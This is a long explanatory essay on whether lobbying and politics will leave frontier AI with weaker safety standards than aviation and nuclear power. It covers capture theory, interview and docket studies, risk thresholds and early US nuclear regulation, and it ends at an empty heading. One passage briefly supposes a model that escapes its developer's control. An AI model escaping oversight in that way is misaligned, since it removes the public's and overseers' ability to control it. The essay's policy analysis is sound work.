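# Whether political pressure will set lower safety standards for AI than for established industries

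## What lower safety standards and political pressure mean

Governments set safety standards for products that can injure or kill many people. A public authority must approve an airliner design, a nuclear reactor or a new medicine before it is used, and can ground, close or withdraw it later. AI has come under this kind of control late and unevenly. Developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) have mostly decided for themselves when a model was safe enough to release. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report to the government. According to an essay published in Lawfare soon afterwards, putting up an apartment building still involved more public oversight than building a frontier model. California, New York and the European Union have since passed AI safety laws, all after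 heavy lobbying.

The prediction that political pressure will lead governments to set lower safety standards for AI than for other dangerous technologies makes two claims, and either can be wrong while the other is right. The first is that AI's standards will be lower. This comparison is only meaningful between similar hazards, since a program that recommends films doesn't need a reactor's safety case. The second is that politics will be the cause, but standards can be low for other reasons. Regulators may not yet know how to measure the danger, testing may cost more than expected, or better evidence may show that the hazard is smaller than people feared. The prediction would be false if AI rules were as strict as those for a comparable hazard, or if they were weaker because of one of these other causes.

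### The parts of a standard

A safety standard is whatever a product must satisfy before or during use, and it has four parts. The first is the accepted level of risk, which may be a number or only a duty to take reasonable care. The second is the burden of proof, which falls either on the maker to show that the product is safe or on the regulator to show that it is dangerous. The third is who checks the proof and how far that person depends on the company. The checker can be a government engineer, an auditor whom the company pays, or the company's own staff, if the regulator has delegated its checking work to the company. The fourth is who, if anyone, has the power to stop the product by refusing a licence, ordering a recall or closing a plant.

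An industry can be strict on one of these and lax on another. A strict numerical limit may do little if the only people who check compliance work for the manufacturer, and even a vaguely worded duty can be effective when an independent inspector enforces it. The claim that AI has lower standards than aviation therefore can't be checked until it specifies which kind of standard is lower. For example, an AI law might require extensive testing but give nobody the power to block a release. The distinction also matters politically, because a company that cannot get a limit relaxed can still ask to do its own checking, and that request will probably attract less notice.

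The United States regulates new medicines through pre-market approval and cars through self-certification. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the trial data and accepted that the drug is safe and effective. A carmaker tests a new model against the federal safety standards, declares that it complies and starts selling it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration checks a sample of cars afterwards and can order a recall. Thin or ambiguous evidence is therefore enough to keep a drug off the market but not to take a car off the road. The car rules are more exacting in one respect, because they fix crash-test limits in advance, whereas the FDA weighs benefit against harm drug by drug.

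### How pressure reaches a standard

Political pressure here means influence on a standard from lobbying, campaign money, national rivalry, elected officials or public alarm. It can raise or lower a standard, though most of the theory concerns how an industry gets what it wants.

The classic account is the economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), which treats regulation as something with a demand and a supply. Industries demand it because the state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidise, and each of these powers can make or ruin a firm. Politicians supply it, and the political process lets fairly small groups obtain it. Stigler concluded that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit", but he allowed that regulation may also be thrust upon an industry (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018).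 The article became the founding text on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* points out that the phrase does not appear in it. Fifty years later, a retrospective in ProMarket listed five core weaknesses in the article and put overclaiming first.

Five years after Stigler, Sam Peltzman turned the idea into a model in which voters push back. Peltzman's politician chooses a regulated price $p$ to maximise political support $M(p, \pi)$, where $\pi$ is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers vote. It rises with profit, because producers vote too, and pay for campaigns. The politician stops where the support lost from a slightly higher price equals the support gained from the extra profit it brings:

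$$-\frac{\partial M}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial \pi}\cdot\frac{d\pi}{dp}$$

The left side is positive, so $d\pi/dp$ must also be positive, which means the price settles below the profit-maximising level. The industry gets some of what it wants, but never all of it. The model carries over reasonably well if we replace price with the laxity of the safety standard. A standard settles somewhere between what firms would choose and what voters would choose, and it moves when either side's influence changes. For example, a widely reported crash makes lax standards riskier for politicians, while years without a crash reduce that risk.

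Peltzman's later reading of Stigler was also milder than the original. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that a rule can do good on balance and still favour big firms. The FDA's requirement for proof is an example, since a large company can afford trials far more easily than a small one.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who bears the costs and who gets the benefits, which helps explain why voters would push back so weakly. In what he called client politics, most of the benefit goes to one small interest and most of the cost falls on everyone else. Kiesling, in *What is Regulatory Capture?*, treats this as another name for capture. A strict AI safety standard would do the reverse, because a handful of developers would bear nearly all the cost while the benefit, a somewhat smaller chance of serious harm,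 would spread over the whole population. Each developer therefore has far more reason to hire lobbyists than almost any citizen has to read the bill. Engstrom (2013) calls such stakes asymmetric. Wilson thought that laws of this kind do pass, but usually after a campaigner or a scandal has drawn public attention. That attention fades while the firms keep lobbying, so one would expect standards to be weakened late, when officials draft the details, set deadlines and enforce the rules.

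Officials can come to share an industry's outlook without being bribed or even persuaded by argument, because they belong to the same circles or defer to people with more technical standing. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this cultural capture, a term taken from earlier work on financial regulation. The paper separates it from information capture, in which companies shape what officials know. A regulator who cannot test a model without the developer's help has to rely on many claims it cannot check, and the developer decides what to disclose.

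Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, thinks that AI is unusually exposed to capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, summarises the reasons as fast innovation, a wide gap in knowledge between firms and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few companies. The last two fit the theory well, because officials lack knowledge and a concentrated industry is easy to organise. The effect of fast innovation is more ambiguous, since it makes a regulator's expertise outdated but can also make a company's favourite loophole obsolete. Metcalf's main worry is that powerful organisations will use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly, and Dickinson takes the same danger as a reason to have no AI-specific rules at all. Both are warning that strict rules may benefit incumbents. This is a different concern from dilution, which is the weakening, narrowing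 or delay of a standard between its proposal and its enforcement, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### What researchers have observed in AI policy

Wei and colleagues wanted to learn which complaint people close to the process have. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes: two with congressional staffers, one current and one former; five with academics and researchers; six with people in American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation; and four with think-tank staff in Europe, one of them British. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy at the time.

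| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and steering university research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts about AI systems | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
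| Media capture | Sponsored content, shared events, personal ties | 7 |

Agenda-setting takes several forms. Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an AI arms race with China, and publishing their own voluntary safety policies, which then became the starting point for any law. A former congressional staffer added that firms like to fight over technical detail, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

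Most of the interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, the danger that Stigler's followers usually stress. This gives limited support to the view that dilution is the likelier problem in AI. The sample was small and not random. The counts record only how many people mentioned a channel of influence, and industry can use a channel heavily without changing any rule. Most interviewees also did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues caution against claiming that it had.

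Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) published a larger catalogue, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They found 249 instances of what they count as capture in 100 articles and sorted them into 27 patterns. Influence over public discussion and expertise came up most often, along with the evasion or contested interpretation of existing law. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that it is against the national interest. The catalogue is useful as a list of things to look for, but it is too broad to measure weakened safety standards, because a company can interpret copyright or antitrust law loosely without lowering the safety standards for its models.

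Both studies rely on what people said or wrote about influence, whereas *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examines the documents that companies and others file. When an American federal agency plans a rule, it normally has to invite written comments and consider them. In theory, an industry could swamp the agency with technical material that nobody else can match. The study took 40 AI-related dockets (public files on proposed rules or requests for information) from ten agencies, containing 13,698 comments. Removing duplicates, unreadable files and comments under two pages left 2,664. The researchers used a language model to extract every source the comments cited and checked the model's accuracy against comments they had annotated by hand. They then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

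Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. Government bodies, civil society groups, universities and trade associations each cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Because these associations often speak for the same firms, companies may be making assertions and leaving the legal arguments to them. All groups commonly cited their own work, but 38 organisations accounted for over half of these self-citations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities.

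Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little sign of information capture. That seems right, but the finding is limited because a company whose advantage lies in unpublished knowledge of its own systems would have little to cite, and its comments would look much like these. Comments are also public, whereas Wei's interviewees talked about dinners and private meetings. It is also unclear how much comments change rules. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The question is still open for AI, since many of the 40 dockets have not led to a rule.

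### The dilution test

There is plenty of evidence that AI companies try to influence policy, but much less about how that influence has affected any particular standard. Research on regulatory capture has long had the same gap. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists routinely treat a plausible story as a proven one. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would grow friendlier to the railroads with age. The letter shows only that one interested lawyer expected the railroads to capture the commission, but generations of writers have quoted it as proof that they did.

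Their own definition requires more. Regulation must move, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and it must do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself", as quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* A reviewer in *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* calls this a high barrier. Applying the definition also requires deciding what the public interest is, which is hard in AI, where Wei's interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed. But a legislature may have passed no statute on AI safety, or may have weakened the bill before passing it.

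A more modest test suits the question better. It borrows from Carpenter and Moss the demand for a visible shift, for an actor behind it and for a serious look at rival explanations, and it asks three things of any standard:

1. Did someone propose a stricter standard, or did one already apply to a comparable hazard?
2. Did the standard weaken after pressure that one can identify?
3. Did new evidence on risk or cost fail to explain the change?

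If the answer to all three questions is yes, politics weakened the standard. The same questions apply to reactor rules, aircraft certifications and AI bills. They also apply to each part of a standard separately, since a bill may keep its testing requirements but lose the power to block a release.

The baseline has to come first because a rule can only be called weaker in comparison with something else. The best baseline is an earlier draft of the same rule, since the two texts can be compared directly. The rules for a comparable hazard are a looser baseline, and people will disagree about which hazards are comparable. But without this second baseline, the test would miss cases where an industry succeeded so early that nobody ever drafted a strict rule. Agenda-setting, the channel that Wei's interviewees named most, works this way. Such cases will usually remain less certain than those where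 a clause was deleted, because there is no moment of weakening to examine.

Political pressure has to be on the record, such as in a lobbying letter, a donation, a veto message or a minister's threat. Timing helps to show that the pressure had an effect, but a standard can weaken after a lobbying campaign for other reasons. Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with the American limit on cotton dust in textile mills. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but he had not excluded the equally possible explanations that the rule survived through inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or public support. When a standard weakens, the other explanations to exclude are new findings about the danger or the cost. These findings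 should date from after the stricter proposal and be large enough to account for the change. Findings from the regulated companies can also count, provided that somebody else was able to check them.

The test is easier to meet than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. It counts pressure from sources other than the industry, such as a government that fears falling behind a rival country, and it doesn't require a repeated pattern or proof of intent. A standard can therefore be diluted even if no one has captured the regulator. A diluted standard can still be good enough, because the original proposal may have been stricter than the hazard required.

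## Numerical risk limits in aviation and nuclear power, and what they would demand of AI

Aviation and nuclear power offer the most exact standards to compare AI with, because their regulators set numerical limits on the risk they will accept. These limits, called risk thresholds, specify the probability and severity of harm allowed. Most AI developers and AI laws have no such thresholds. Whether AI's standards are therefore lower or only different depends on what the thresholds measure and whether anyone could calculate equivalents for AI.

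### What the limits measure

The best-known risk figure in aviation is one in a billion. A "failure condition" is a dangerous state of an aircraft caused by one or more faults, and it is catastrophic if it would kill many people and normally destroy the aircraft. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules require every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. The figure applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA states that it is not a goal for the accident rate. Meeting the figure is not enough, because as a rule no single fault may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely the fault. A low calculated probability also doesn't make a design acceptable if experience shows that the failure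 can happen.

The British nuclear limits are set on the risk to a person rather than on a machine. They date from *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which the Health and Safety Executive, then the licensing authority for reactors, wrote for the general public. If a plant exposes any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, the risk is unacceptable. Below 1 in a million, it is "broadly acceptable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation now licenses British reactors, and its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) has the same two figures.

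Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An operator can't refuse a second backup pump merely because it would cost slightly more than it is worth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that regulators of American reactors and international shipping have adopted versions of the principle, though critics find it vague and blame it for excessive caution.

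The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines its safety goals relative to existing risks. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living within a mile already face, an increase of about 1 in 2 million a year. A second goal sets the same 0.1% limit for cancer deaths over a wider area. Because such deaths are hard to calculate, NRC staff also use a simpler benchmark, which is that damage to the reactor core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. This figure is not comparable with the British 1 in 10,000, because core damage may kill no one if the containment building holds. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met the benchmark would average one damaged core per century.

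| Limit | What it applies to | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| FAA guidance | One catastrophic failure condition on an airliner | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| UK, unacceptable above | Death of any one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| UK, broadly acceptable below | Death of any one member of the public | 1 in 1 million a year |
| UK, unacceptable above | Accidents at one site that kill 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year |
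| UK, broadly acceptable below | Accidents at one site that kill 100 or more | 1 in 10 million a year |
| US safety goal | Prompt death of someone living within a mile | About 1 in 2 million a year |
| US benchmark | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |

### Where the numbers came from

These figures look like findings of engineering, but people chose them. In the 1960s, British officials who were certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours. They guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in aircraft systems, so they allowed the new aircraft one such accident per 10 million hours. Checking that all possible failures together stayed under this total proved impractical. The officials therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

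$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and says the values have not changed since because aircraft designed with them have proved acceptably safe in service. That is a good reason to keep the values, but they are based on an old accident rate, a rough guess and a convenient assumption. An airliner with 300 such failure conditions could meet the limit for each one and still have three times the original total risk.

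Britain's limits came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, since public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk". Many experts at the time thought the subject too hard for the public to understand, but HSE published a document with its figures, invited comments, and revised it in 1992 after a second inquiry, at Hinkley Point.

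HSE set the ceiling for workers at 1 in 1,000 a year because that was about the highest risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. It judged that the public's ceiling should be at least ten times lower. This gave 1 in 10,000, which was also the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of electrocution at home, which doesn't lead most people to change their behaviour. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, proposed a stricter limit for the public of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general and made Barnes's figure the benchmark for new nuclear stations, noting that they could broadly achieve it.

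Other regulators made similar comparisons. The NRC, for example, compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor in generating electricity. Koessler and colleagues reviewed limits across several industries and concluded that most regulators had copied each other's limits and few had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. As a result, limits on one person's risk have converged, often at one in a million. But the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

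The numbers also have limited legal force. The FAA's circular is guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another way to comply. ONR states that its risk framework has no legal status, and that the legal duty is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The numbers are effective because the officials who use them can refuse a licence.

They are also still open to revision. ONR (2026), a consultation presented as enabling innovation and growth, proposed replacing "targets" with "risk indicators" and raising several of the radiation doses below which inspectors leave an operator alone by a factor of five to ten. The limits on the risk of death remain unchanged for now, while ONR waits for the findings of a government panel on tolerable nuclear risk.

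### A worked example

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within the next ten years. The 1% is an assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured the true figure. If the risk is the same every year, the annual probability $p$ satisfies

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.99, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.001.$$

Because the event would kill everyone, each person's risk equals the event's probability, about 1 in 1,000 a year. That is ten times the limit above which British regulators call a risk to the public unacceptable, and a thousand times the level they call broadly acceptable. It equals the limit for workers in the most dangerous trades, who are paid and can resign. The assumed AI risk would slightly more than double a 20-year-old man's chance of dying within the year, which was about 1 in 1,100 in the mortality figures that HSE quoted in 1992.

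The result depends heavily on the assumption:

| Assumed chance over ten years | Each person's risk per year | Compared with the limit for one person (1 in 10,000) | Compared with the limit for 100 or more deaths (1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 95 | About 100 times higher | About 1,000 times higher |
| 1% | About 1 in 1,000 | 10 times higher | 100 times higher |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 10,000 | Equal | 10 times higher |
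| 0.01% | About 1 in 100,000 | 10 times lower | Equal |
| 0.001% | About 1 in 1 million | 100 times lower | 10 times lower |

Anyone who thinks AI already meets the British limit for one person must therefore believe the chance of extinction this decade is below 1 in 1,000. To call the risk broadly acceptable, they must put it below 1 in 100,000. Between those two figures, ALARP would apply, and a developer who wanted to skip further precautions, such as another few months of testing, would have to show that they would cost grossly more than they were worth.

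ONR tells its inspectors that periods of heightened risk can be acceptable, but that an operator may not justify one solely by averaging the risk over a longer time, or solely by pointing out that the period will be short. Under that rule, it would not be enough to argue that the danger is temporary and should be averaged over a lifetime, even though a 1% risk spread over 80 years comes to about 1 in 8,000 a year, only just above the limit.

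The last column of the table matters more than the third, because a limit on one person's risk takes no account of how many people die together. A plant that endangered one neighbour and a plant that could kill 10,000 people at once could both just meet it. Regulators therefore set a second, stricter limit for large accidents. They also do this because a very large accident can make land and buildings unusable, and because people dread some kinds of death, such as death from radiation, more than others. Some authorities are much stricter than Britain's. Under a Swiss limit that Koessler and colleagues cite, accidents with 1,000 deaths are unacceptable if their probability exceeds 1 in a billion a year, and the assumed AI risk is a million times higher.

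No regulator's scale extends to the death of everyone, and probably none could. If an event that kills 8 billion people had to cause no more expected deaths than a 100-death accident at the British limit, its probability would have to stay below about 1 in 8 trillion a year, which nobody could demonstrate for anything. The limits on individual risk are a more useful comparison, though they understate what regulators would want.

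Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour covers a single failure condition, so comparing it directly with the overall risk from AI can mislead. The assumed AI risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is about 1 in 9 million per hour, close to Concorde's allowance of 1 in 10 million for all such conditions together. The larger difference is that a passenger bears the risk for a few hours at a time, whereas everyone would bear the risk from AI continuously.

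HSE also suggested one looser figure, which a defender of AI could fairly quote. Where society has little choice but to accept a major risk, such as a freak tide overtopping the Thames Barrier, HSE suggested that people will tolerate a risk of at most 1 in 1,000 a year, the same as in the example. This figure was for disasters that kill hundreds or thousands of people, and HSE added that society might reasonably demand a lower risk where it has some choice, as it does with nuclear power. The claim that China will build advanced AI whatever America does would, if true, bring AI closer to the case of the tide, because society would have less choice about accepting the risk.

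Several companies are building frontier models, so they would have to share any limit on the total risk from AI. HSE noted that any reactor in a programme could be the one that has the accident, so what matters is the combined risk of all the plants. Five equally risky developers could each use only a fifth of the total limit. The total also has to cover every kind of harm, so a limit for AI-assisted bioweapons alone would have to be stricter than a limit for AI as a whole. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit about equal to their sum.

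### What AI developers use instead

AI developers rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safety measures. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to help terrorists make a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards before release, and then test each new model for that ability. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues published the first full proposal for using risk thresholds in AI. They found policies based on capability thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm it would accept. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to say at what point severe risks would become intolerable, but the text let them define that point by capabilities, estimated risk or the safeguards in place.

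The numbers in AI law don't set a maximum level of risk. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, and President Biden's executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of $10^{26}$. These thresholds only identify models for closer attention. California's 2025 law defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), but doesn't set a maximum probability. The EU Act comes closest to a risk limit by requiring that the remaining risk of a "high-risk" system be "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

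The field also doesn't seem close to agreeing on a figure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists both setting risk criteria and deciding how much risk to accept as unsolved problems. In established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria first, then estimates the risk and compares the two. According to the paper, safety practices for frontier models often depart from this procedure and may even undermine it. For instance, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

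An advantage of capability thresholds is that developers can test what a model can do with much less uncertainty than they can estimate how many people it will harm. But risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was, and that this can make a threshold too strict. A capability threshold is therefore not necessarily laxer than a risk threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether it is, because the developer hasn't said what level of risk lies behind it. Two thresholds in the same policy, such as those for biology and autonomy, may unintentionally correspond to very different risks.

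Their proposal combines the two. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and work out the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company uses for everyday decisions. The NRC uses its safety goals in a similar way, to judge whether existing plants need new requirements. Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform the decision but not settle it until the estimates improve. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide what risk is acceptable.

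Many AI harms, such as cyberattacks, already happen without AI. For these, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit "marginal risk", the increase that a model causes over some baseline. The increase has to be measured in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. Choosing the baseline is harder. It could be a world without AI, a world with competitors' current models, or a world with the models competitors are expected to release soon. In the last case, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

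If the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack is 1%, and every developer accepts an increase of 0.1 percentage points over the models already available, ten such releases would double the chance to 2% without anyone exceeding a limit. Nuclear limits also apply to added risk, but they measure it against a world without the plant, and an operator can't justify a dangerous reactor by pointing to another one nearby. Under the same approach, an AI developer could not use the risks its competitors had already created to justify those of its own model.

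### Whether the comparison is fair

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, wants governments to treat AI companies like other companies. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that in "all other powerful industries" a company innovates and then has to show independent experts appointed by the government that the benefits outweigh the harms. He would start with AI products that raise the risk of suicide in children, because almost all American voters agree on that, and later add models that could teach terrorists to make bioweapons.

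"All" is too strong, since American carmakers certify their own cars. Tegmark's description is also closer to drug approval than to a numerical limit. But the claim holds for the industries whose products can do the most damage at once. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compared AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, governments commonly define the acceptable risk, developers must show that they meet it, and outside bodies keep inspecting them. AI relied mainly on self-governance and voluntary commitments.

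Critics answer that nobody can yet estimate the risk from AI well enough to hold it against a limit, and Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds, agree that this is their main weakness. HSE gives a simplified example of what a reactor estimate involves. Records from similar equipment show that the main pumps feeding water to the boilers fail about once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut down, and tests and experience suggest that the shutdown system fails about once in 100,000 attempts. The chance of both failures together is

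$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \text{ per year},$$

which HSE regarded as remote enough, provided that no single event could cause both. Where a sequence of faults is likelier than that, the assessor may demand a second emergency pump, and perhaps a different power source for it in case the electricity fails.

AI has no records comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power. There have been few serious incidents to learn from, researchers understand poorly why models fail, and much of the danger comes from people acting deliberately. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A risk estimate made under these conditions could be worse than none, since a company can choose the assumptions that give the answer it wants. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing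 the estimate among several assessors to make this harder. For a biological attack, one assessor would judge only how much a model helps someone come up with the idea, another how much it helps them acquire the pathogen, and so on, so that no assessor controls the result.

Reactor risk estimates were never as certain as they look, however. HSE admitted that engineering judgement had to fill many gaps in the data, that nobody could be sure the analysis had covered everything, and that it would be wrong to take a figure like 1 in a million literally. How regulators handled risks they couldn't estimate is more instructive. Software was one such risk, because no one can test a complex program on every possible input. In 1992, HSE's answer was to accept no claim that safety software would fail less than about once in 10,000 demands, and to insist that modern plants back it up with a simpler, hard-wired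 system. The FAA likewise doesn't think it feasible to put probabilities on pilots' errors. It wants evidence that the crew will notice a problem and can deal with it, and if they can't, the manufacturer has to change the design or the task. Where data can't confirm an important assumption, the FAA wants an extra margin of safety.

In both industries, uncertainty counts against the manufacturer. Under the same rule, an AI developer who can't show how reliable a model is would have to limit what depends on it or add safeguards that work even if the model misbehaves.

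The lack of reliable estimates is a technical reason for AI to have no numerical limit, so the dilution test can't treat the missing limit by itself as evidence of political pressure. But the lack of estimates doesn't explain why a developer can usually release a model without anyone's permission, because a regulator can have the power to refuse permission before it has a numerical limit. Britain began licensing nuclear installations under an Act of 1959, almost thirty years before HSE published its limits.

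Another objection is that AI is general-purpose, like electricity. A developer can't foresee every use of a model, so it seems unfair to hold the developer responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but reply that courts face the same problem and solve it by limiting which consequences count. A regulator could include direct harm to users and attacks by malicious ones, but leave out workers who lose their jobs. The case for a limit is strongest where one event could do enormous harm and there is no other company between the developer and the victim to hold accountable. HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 also applied across industries, limiting the risk that a member of the public should have to bear from any large plant.

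The generality of AI does strengthen the case for a looser limit in one way, because its benefits could be unusually wide. To weigh benefit against risk, shipping regulators have tried calculating how much benefit aviation provides per death, using company revenue to measure benefit. Revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute to science and medicine. In HSE's mortality figures, a man of 60 had a 1 in 65 chance of dying within the year. If AI improved medicine enough to cut that by a tenth, he would gain more than he lost from an added 1 in 1,000 risk of death. A man of 20 would lose more than he gained, and people who would never be born if AI caused a catastrophe would gain nothing.

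Finally, critics point out that sector regulators already cover many uses of AI. Software that helps to fly an airliner has to satisfy the FAA, and a separate limit on the underlying model could duplicate that work. This argument is good for accidents in ordinary use but much weaker for the harms in the worked example, because someone building a pathogen would not ask a regulator for approval, and no sector regulator is responsible for a model that escapes its developer's control. The FAA can keep an unreliable model out of the cockpit, but it cannot stop the developer from releasing that model for other uses.

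## Nuclear power in the United States and Japan

Numerical limits on nuclear risk protect the public only if a regulator will enforce them against an industry the government wants to grow. For two decades, one agency in the United States both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Japan had a similar arrangement until after the 2011 Fukushima accident. American rules became much stricter after 1979, and many people think they became too strict. Since 2025 the federal government has been loosening them, partly to supply electricity for AI.

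### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, chiefly to build weapons. In 1954 it opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC both to encourage them and to protect the public. These duties conflicted in 1956, when the AEC's outside advisers on reactor safety found too little evidence that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit could run there without endangering people. The AEC granted the construction permit anyway and at first refused to publish the advice. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the advisers' group, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in law and making its reports public. Part of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody was hurt.

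A bigger dispute concerned emergency cooling. Even after shutdown, a reactor's fuel gives off enough heat to melt itself, so if a main pipe breaks, emergency pumps have to flood the core quickly. Reactors became so much larger in the 1960s that engineers could no longer assume the containment building would hold a melted core, which made the pumps the main protection. In 1970 and 1971, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tried emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor. Most of the water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core.

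In June 1971 Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, two engineers on the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), warned that nobody could predict the performance of emergency core cooling systems well enough to base reactor licensing on it. The AEC still issued interim criteria that month, without first asking for comments, and continued to license reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, then a small group of academics in Massachusetts, challenged the criteria at public hearings that ran from early 1972 into 1973. Researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they shared the doubts. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge laboratory and had pressed for more safety research, lost his job in 1973 and later said his stand on safety was the reason.

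In a September 1972 memo, Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), proposed that the agency stop accepting a type of small reactor containment that uses a pool of water to condense steam. Joseph Hendrie, a senior official in the licensing division, replied that the idea was attractive in some ways but that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". The AEC kept licensing the design. An early version of it, General Electric's Mark I, housed the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima.

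Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. The reform probably passed so easily because it suited both critics of the old commission, who wanted a regulator without a conflict of interest, and President Nixon, who after the Arab oil embargo wanted one that would license plants faster.

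The final cooling rule, issued at the end of 1973, was stricter than the interim one. It cut the highest permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. The NRC loosened the standard only after experiments on a small working reactor in Idaho found that emergency cooling performed better than the rule assumed. In 1988, it let operators use more realistic calculations.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

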